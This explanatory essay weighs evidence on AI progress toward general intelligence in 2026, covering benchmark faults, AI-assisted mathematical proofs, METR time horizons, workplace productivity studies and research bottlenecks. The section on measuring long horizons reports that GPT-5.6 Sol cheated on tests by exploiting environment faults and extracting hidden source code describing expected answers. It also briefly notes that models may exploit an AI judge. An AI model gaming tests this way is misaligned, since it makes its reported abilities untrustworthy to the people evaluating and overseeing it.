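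The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. In a December 2024 article about an early version of o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Beating one set of puzzles doesn't meet this criterion if he can make another. But each new set has stayed difficult for less time than the last. The first remained difficult for about five years, the second for little more than one, and the third for about six months.

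Chollet, a harsh critic of the industry's focus on language models, said in 2024 that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model, so he was not judging Astra.

### Faulty tests

Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 rose sharply, as they had on ARC-AGI. The test contains research-level problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best model scored about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, Astra scored about 98%, missing one problem, which it later solved.

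The two scores come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would equal less than 9% on the rest, so the improvement was still very large. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to many of its problems, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

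SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing bugs in real software, had worse faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of these (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. An engineer who fixed every bug correctly would score only about 84% if those tests rejected the fixes. A model could score higher by reproducing accepted fixes memorized in training, and the audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

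Faulty test answers made models look worse than they were, and leaked answers made them look better. Both errors can affect the same score, so small differences between models on such a test mean very little.

### What AI systems proved in autumn 2026

A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million prize problems. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to model how liquids and gases flow. The question is whether a smooth flow can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed. OpenAI's internal system found that it can, in a version where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows such a force.

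OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

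On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The success rate was about 9% if each group answered one problem, though a group may cover several. The average result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI supplied Lean versions of many of the proofs, but not all.

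The most famous result came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers. It implies that for any x above 2,656, a standard estimate of the number of primes up to x is wrong by less than

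√x × ln x / 8π

For x = 1,000,000 this limit is about 550. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. People had checked enormous numbers of cases, but nobody had proved that the limit always holds.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program called the kernel checks that it does. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written the kernel independently in several languages, so the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

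A correct proof is no use if it proves the wrong statement. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked for this within a day. They used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the version of the hypothesis that specialists had already examined for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several checkers accepted an exported copy of the proof, including two that have been formally proven never to accept a false one. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

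The Riemann hypothesis is therefore about as certain as a new theorem can be. The proof also covers a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge expects the method to prove the broader extended hypothesis, but has not yet shown that it does.

The other results of the autumn are less secure:

| Claim | Announced | Checks so far | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code, which Hansen thinks contains a solution | A paper that matches the code |
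| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean versions of many proofs | Lean versions of the rest, and experts' assessment |
| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, and disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proofs released for experts to study | Published confirmation |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | 26 October | None in public | The 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI has withheld |
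| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | 20 November | Several independent checks of statement and proof | A complete explanation that people can follow |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | None by outsiders | A numerical certificate on which the proof depends |

The last claim in the table, by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, would be stronger than OpenAI's September result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that the pair's online repository lists the certificate as unreleased. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed on 21 November that the Riemann hypothesis proof addressed the right problem, although the article states that no outsider had confirmed this for either of the November proofs.

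*Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote with amazement about further results in late November. OpenAI claims to have found the exact limit on how efficiently a computer can multiply large matrices. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately presented proofs about VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation that theorists believed to be different.

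The Clay Institute has not accepted any of the AI solutions. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the Riemann prize, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The delay in awarding the prize is not evidence of a fault in the proof.

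### How much people contributed

Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. He started from a 1969 argument in which Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting. The basic trick is to construct a polynomial that is zero at every solution one wants to count. If the polynomial has degree d and is zero m times over at each of N solutions, then mN cannot exceed d, so

N ≤ d / m

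A large m gives a tight limit. Mathematicians use derivatives to show that a polynomial is zero many times over at a point, but whole numbers have no direct equivalent of a derivative.

Alpöge found a simplified problem in which two different ideas helped with this obstacle, and steered the work towards a similar case. The substitute for derivatives was a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed using a chain of √X steps for a sum of length X. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes Alpöge, who calls this one of tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports his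 warning that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Claude and its human partner to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Claude did not solve the problem alone, and we don't know whether it could have solved it with a less expert partner. Another company's model also seems to have contributed, since Alpöge's timeline begins with a result about Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

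The 722 manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do without such help. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. People selected the problems but apparently didn't guide the proofs. Each result is much less famous than the Riemann hypothesis.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge as evidence of general intelligence. It took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars' worth of computing. Human mathematicians had also laid the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing the strategy that Alpöge and Buckmaster used for related fluid equations. Alpöge and Buckmaster released their results on the same day as OpenAI. Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that mathematicians had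 been exchanging rumours about the proof's origins, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

### Solving problems and building theory

People posed all the famous problems in the table, so Wolf's objection that models answer questions but don't ask new ones still stands. But solving a problem can require new theory. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

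The chain of theta lifts may be such a connection, but mathematicians don't yet know how widely useful it will be. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that the question in science is "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago was more generous, comparing Alpöge to someone who had found the right book in a library of every possible book. He wrote that "the work on RH can begin".

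On 25 November Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude's help, published two much shorter versions of the proof, one of about 300,000 lines that is meant to be readable and another of 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the 76,000-line version and found no error. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary. Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for mathematicians with the help of several AI models. His second draft is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of some intermediate results.

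Claude can find and simplify proofs, and models can help explain them. There is less evidence that models can decide which concepts a field needs. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz mentions an OpenAI paper that may do some theory-building, but its originality is uncertain because of a dispute over what it should have cited.

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates argues that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the most difficult of all mental activities, and compares this to AlphaGo's move 37. Even if he is right, the tasks people find hardest need not require the most general ability. Most people find long multiplication harder than recognising a friend, but machines mastered long multiplication much earlier.

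### Work that no program can check

Amodei told Patel that his one fundamental doubt was about tasks whose results are hard to verify. Mathematics has an unusual advantage here because a model can make thousands of bad attempts and people can ignore every proof that Lean rejects. Checking is slower or less certain in other fields.

| Work | How someone finds out whether it is good | Main difficulty |
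|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software checks each step | The statement may be the wrong one |
| Code | Software runs tests | The tests may be incomplete or wrong |
| Experimental science | A laboratory does the experiment | Time, cost and noisy results |
| Choice of research question | Researchers see where it leads | The answer may take years |
| Fiction | People read it | Readers disagree |

Researchers have measured how far RL on checkable tasks improves other skills, though mostly with small open models. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng, Hao, Liu and colleagues compared training in six areas. Models readily improved at mathematics, code and science when trained on other areas, but they improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when trained on those tasks. The researchers point out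 that only the first three areas are common in pretraining text.

The evidence partly supports both Amodei and Patel. Skills did transfer, as Amodei expects, but mainly to areas the model already knew well. For unfamiliar kinds of work, developers still needed specific training tasks, as Patel would predict. Skills may transfer more in much larger models.

Whether mathematical training improves other skills also depends on the kind of training. Huan, Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics. Copies trained with RL also did better in other areas, including some that required little reasoning, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Because the starting model and the subject were the same, this is good evidence that RL itself can produce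 skills that transfer.

But the tasks in both studies had answers that the researchers could score. Neither study shows whether a model that gets better at proofs also gets better at writing novels or choosing research questions. Developers can train a model on those tasks directly by having another model judge its work, but the first model may then learn to exploit the judge, as in Karpathy's example.

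Language models seem to lag well behind in fiction. The journalist Kelsey Piper has tried to get them to write a scene in the style of classic detective stories. She gives them the text leading up to a scene in an obscure book and compares their continuations. According to thezvi, she finds it very hard to get good prose out of them, and says they write better when she asks them to predict what comes next. When she asks them to write, they produce what she calls "their usual prancing prose-y nonsense".

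If she is right, pretraining has given the models more literary ability than they normally show, and later training may have taught them bad habits, which would be easier to fix than a missing ability. But this is one person's informal experiment, and Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the ten-ability definition of AGI, thinks Google's new Gemini model is great at writing. There is no automated way to check which of them is right. Amodei's definition requires extremely good novels, and none of these reports comes close to showing that a model can write one.

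The evidence on research judgement is more encouraging but just as informal. Piper says the same Gemini models are the best at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis, and that they pick out valuable findings and sometimes suggest follow-up work she hadn't thought of. Suggesting a good next step is easier than choosing a research programme that will occupy a group for five years. AI research lies somewhere in between, because software can quickly check whether a change lowers a model's loss but not whether a new idea will work at a much larger scale.

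A theory in physics has to agree with experiments as well as be mathematically sound. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI will struggle more in fields that depend more on experiments. It reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. This is weak evidence for the argument, since physicists have also failed to produce one for about a century.

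The wider argument is sound, but the main obstacle is time. An experiment can show that something works before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers discovered how it reduces pain. But if 3% of a model's proposed experiments succeeded and each took two weeks, a laboratory running them one at a time would wait more than a year, on average, for its first success, whereas software can check thousands of proofs in a day. More laboratories would help, but they cost far more than copies of a proof checker.

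It can also be hard to establish what an AI contributed to an experimental discovery. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have recognised the importance of other people's results or extended them, which would be useful but much less impressive than finding the system independently. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work, but to determine who discovered them, outsiders would need to see what the Copenhagen group told Claude and what Claude proposed before and after that.

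## Whether AI systems can do whole jobs without learning on the job

Proving a theorem is a single task with a fixed goal, and software can check the result, whereas an employee handles many tasks at once, often has to find out from colleagues what needs doing, and gets better at the job over months. Amodei thinks broad training and a long context window may make up for the models' inability to retain what they learn on the job. The evidence on this comes from timed tests, samples of paid work, and companies that already use the models.

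### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

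METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR uses self-contained tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as training a small classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve for the probability of success p on a task of length t, which one can write as

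p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
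| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The first five horizons come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last two dates are when METR published its results. The newest result comes from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the one-week figure and for a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, so by late 2027 models would complete half of the tasks that take a person ten weeks. That would cover the tasks of "hours, days or weeks" in Amodei's definition, at least for the kind of work METR tests.

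### What 50% success leaves out

Few clients would keep a contractor who failed half of their assignments, so METR also calculates 80% horizons. Claude Mythos Preview's was 3 hours 6 minutes.

If a model had the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, whatever had happened before, its chance of completing a task of length t would be e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be 0.693/λ. Its 80% horizon would be 0.223/λ, or 0.32 times as long. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon would then be at least 5.1 hours, but the measured value is only about three-fifths of that.

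The shortfall suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model. Mythos Preview fails at some fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, and completes some very long ones. METR found more direct evidence of this in GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Consistent failures are easier for an employer to manage than random ones, because the employer can avoid giving the model tasks it always fails, once it knows which those are.

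METR's curve also allows a rough estimate of how long a task can be when a customer needs a 99% chance of success. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, β is 0.84, and doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.8. The 99% horizon would then be about 4 minutes, compared with 14 minutes if the failure rate were constant. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, so the 4-minute figure only illustrates how much shorter than 16 hours a task must be for a model to complete it dependably.

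### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used until the autumn. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, they can't be used to measure the upper limit of its ability. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The times tasks take humans are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured times for only five of the 31 long ones and relied on estimates for the others.

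Cheating makes the problem worse. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such runs, and METR did not trust either number.

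METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In late November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. Counting the people who tried and failed raised horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that many professionals fail is harder than the successful times suggest. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might make the doubling time wrong too, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data.

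### What a week-long horizon means at work

METR gives people and models the same written instructions and little background. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in that time, and warns that someone who already knows the project would be faster. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), mentions estimates that such a person could be as much as ten times faster. If so, work that takes a newcomer a week would take an experienced colleague about half a day. Much of that difference comes from learning on the job.

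Results from inside AI companies fit this better than they fit the headline figure. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents, working on their own in October, had completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably between two and three hours, compared with a week on METR's tasks. A tenfold gap between newcomers and insiders would explain most of the difference.

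Naam thinks the discrepancy is far more damaging. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that projections from METR's chart overestimate these lengths by factors of 41 and 33. Dividing by ten to account for the advantage of insiders still leaves a three- or fourfold gap. Real work seems to contain more short tasks that agents fail. METR's own research also suggests this, since the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically.

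Naam also argues that AI is improving much more slowly in real work than on the chart. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. Between March and October, success on the two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%, which nearly tripled the odds of success. In March, those odds halved each time task length doubled. By that measure, the gain equals about one and a half doublings of task length in seven months, or one every four to five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend. Naam, however, measured growth at 80% success, from June to October. Agents may be getting better at hard tasks while still failing at some easy ones, which would be a serious obstacle to giving them a whole job.

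Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to serve models to users. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looked finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. A researcher does all three kinds of task in the same week, so an agent that monitors runs well but writes serving code badly saves time without replacing anyone.

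Differences between fields are larger still. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from different starting points. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Tests based on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. The projects had taken people almost 29 hours on average. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have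 improved a great deal since October 2025, so this figure is a baseline rather than an estimate of what they can do now.

Like the agents, a freelancer usually starts a project new to the client, so the agents' failures can't be blamed on an inability to learn over months. Many of the projects required drawings, models or video of a professional standard, and the agents seem to have lacked the skill to produce them.

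The full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test that Amodei cited to Patel, was 20.6% in June 2026. Full completion is a strict standard, but an expense report missing its last page is of little use to the customer who asked for it.

*GDPx*, published in November by Max Kan, Andrew Megalaa and Dylan Patel (2026), tests AI on professional work in eleven fields, including law, finance, chip design and biology. The best model scored 12%. They chose the fields where they expect AI to earn the most money and left out others, such as insurance and government, so the score is weak evidence about office work in general. They also designed the test to be hard for the strongest models. A low score therefore shows that there is room to improve, but how fast scores rise will be more informative.

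METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing a good test requires a sense of what colleagues already know and what would change their minds. METR's result doesn't show whether a model could pick this up by working with them for a year or would need better judgement to begin with.

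None of these tests follows a model through months in the same job. The closest measurement is still from October 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage. A model could do very well on every test described here and still score zero for long-term memory storage.

### What happens when programmers use AI

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they had spent years on and knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, although they believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster. An assistant with no knowledge of the code is least useful to people with this much experience of it.

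A follow-up that METR described in February 2026 gives weak evidence that AI tools had become more helpful. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, and that interval also included no effect. Many programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this made the tools look less useful than they were. The programmers' reluctance is some evidence that the tools had become useful, though the first trial gives reason to distrust programmers' impressions.

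Patel raised the first trial with Amodei, who answered that the productivity gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous". He said the company is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about them, and that it sees the results every few months when it launches a model. But Anthropic also had more chips and more staff for each launch, so we can't tell from the launches alone how much the tools contributed.

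Later studies counted output. He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that pull requests, the changes that programmers submit to a shared codebase, had reached 2.09 times their baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan summarised their work in September in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

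These numbers are compatible with a large improvement in one part of the job. Suppose that writing code takes up 36% of the work behind a release, that AI makes this part 2.8 times faster, and that everything else takes as long as before. The total time falls to

0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77

of what it was, so a team can make 1.3 times as many releases, the same rise of 30%. The other 64% might be deciding what to build, reviewing code and talking to users. The real explanation may differ, since extra activity can also mean more discarded work, but the example shows why a huge gain on one task need not transform a job. To speed up releases much further, AI would have to take over the rest of the work too.

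Amodei makes a similar distinction. In 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of the lines of code within three to six months, and he later told Patel that this had come true at Anthropic and some of its customers. But he called it "a very weak criterion". The next stages he described were AI writing all the lines of code, then doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and then doing all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers might move on to managing the models, and a large fall in demand for them would come later still.

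### The dispute over diffusion

Patel asked where the renaissance of new software was, if programmers had become so productive. Amodei answered that people and organisations take time to adopt a technology, a process called diffusion. Patel calls this "cope", an excuse for what models can't do. He argues that copies of a vetted model would be much easier to take on than new staff if they could do the same work, yet employers around the world still pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages. He concludes that the models must lack something that people have.

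Amodei answers with the example of Claude Code. Startups adopt it many months before, say, a large food company does, even though it is easy to set up and a programmer at either could start using it equally quickly. The large company's lawyers and security staff have to approve the product, its leaders have to justify spending perhaps $50 million, and then someone has to introduce it to 3,000 developers. He expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

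His example is good evidence that organisational delay exists, since the startup and the food company can buy the same model, but not that delay is the main reason people still do most jobs. That is easier to judge where almost nothing stands in the way of adoption. OpenAI's researchers have early access to the best agents, and in October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices. Researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Yet the agents, working alone, still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Patel has also kept the people who work on his podcast, though he needs no one's permission to replace them.

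So Patel is right that the models still lack abilities that most jobs require. Amodei does not really deny this. He told Patel in the same conversation that he did not believe AI was "basically at AGI", and his argument about diffusion is mostly about what will happen once the abilities exist. They disagree more about how much of the remaining gap comes from the models' failure to learn on the job. The evidence from OpenAI can't settle that, because an agent that fails at a three-hour task may lack skill, judgement or background knowledge instead.

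Some obstacles are hard to classify as either slow adoption or a limitation of the models. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new record for autonomy, such as Mythos Preview's, will not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. If a company hesitates because it can't tell when a model will fail, the delay is partly due to the model's unreliability. An experienced employee often knows when to ask for help, and a model that consistently asked when it needed help would probably be adopted faster, even if it were no better at the work itself.

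### What revenue and adoption can settle

Amodei says Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. Its annualized revenue was $14 billion in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that the annualized figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

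Growth like this suggests that the models are good at more than tests. Companies are renewing and enlarging their orders, and they would presumably stop if the tools were useless. But $65 billion is only about 0.13% of the wages Patel mentions. A company can earn that much by selling programmers an assistant that speeds up part of their work but doesn't do anyone's whole job. Revenue could also stay low for a while after models became able to do whole jobs, as Amodei expects, so a low figure wouldn't prove that they lacked the ability.

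The share of American firms that use AI has grown far more slowly than Anthropic's revenue. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the Census Bureau's question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026. Anthropic sells to customers around the world, so the two trends aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that much of the extra revenue comes from existing users buying more. This could be because the models are very valuable for some kinds of work, above all programming, and much less so for others, or because most firms are slow to adopt AI.

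The Census figure is also a weak test of ability because a firm that drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has handed a whole department to agents. New companies would provide better evidence, since they have no old software to connect and no long approval process, and can design every job around the models from the first day. If models could do whole jobs and only habit kept established firms from using them that way, new companies in accounting, insurance and law, as well as in software, should soon be able to compete with those firms while employing a small fraction of the staff. If the new companies keep hiring people for the same positions, and say that the models never get to know their customers, Patel's explanation would look much stronger.

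## How much a large population of AI experts would speed up research

Suppose that models overcame these problems and a company could run a million copies that did a scientist's whole job. The speed of research would then depend on what it needs besides good scientists. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows an idea from economics to think about this. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, so economists would say that its marginal return to pilots is low. He proposes asking about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that could hold the geniuses back:

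- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex to predict. If an error in a chaotic system grows tenfold every week, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only three weeks.
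- People impose constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a chip.

### The claim about biology

Amodei, who used to work in biology, estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. These discoveries are often new tools for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, which would produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

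He argues that these discoveries depend more on talent than on money or equipment. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful work often began as cheap side projects. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

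These reasons are suggestive, but the evidence for each has another explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, so repeated success partly reflects resources. People remember the cheap side projects that worked and forget the ones that didn't. Part of the 25-year delay with CRISPR was a wait for data, which is on Amodei's list of limits. Researchers described the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, but several groups did not report until 2005 that the stretches between them matched viruses. They could find those matches only because other scientists had sequenced the viruses by then.

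Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10, even though that is at least as fast on average. His reason is that experiments and new equipment take time and need several rounds of improvement. Even a thousand laboratories working in parallel could not finish a two-year animal study in a month. Anthropic's disputed enzyme discovery is too unclear to test any of these estimates.

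### The bottleneck argument

The strongest objection grants that the models are brilliant. It rests on Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, which is the general form of the earlier calculation about coding and software releases. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the remainder doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If AI makes 80% of research 100 times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8, times faster. Making the fast part infinitely fast would raise this only to 5. A tenfold speed-up, which Amodei predicts for biology, would require the unchanged part to take up no more than about 9% of current research time. That share seems far too low for biology, where researchers spend weeks growing cells and years following patients.

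Economists have a more general version, in which a production process is a chain that can fail at its weakest link. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), argued that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back growth even when machines do nearly everything else. The outcome depends on how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the example above, where 80% of the work becomes 100 times faster, a standard formula gives these results:

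| How well the fast work can replace the slow work | σ | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | none |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 4.8-fold |
| Moderately | 1 | 40-fold |
| Well | 2 | 67-fold |

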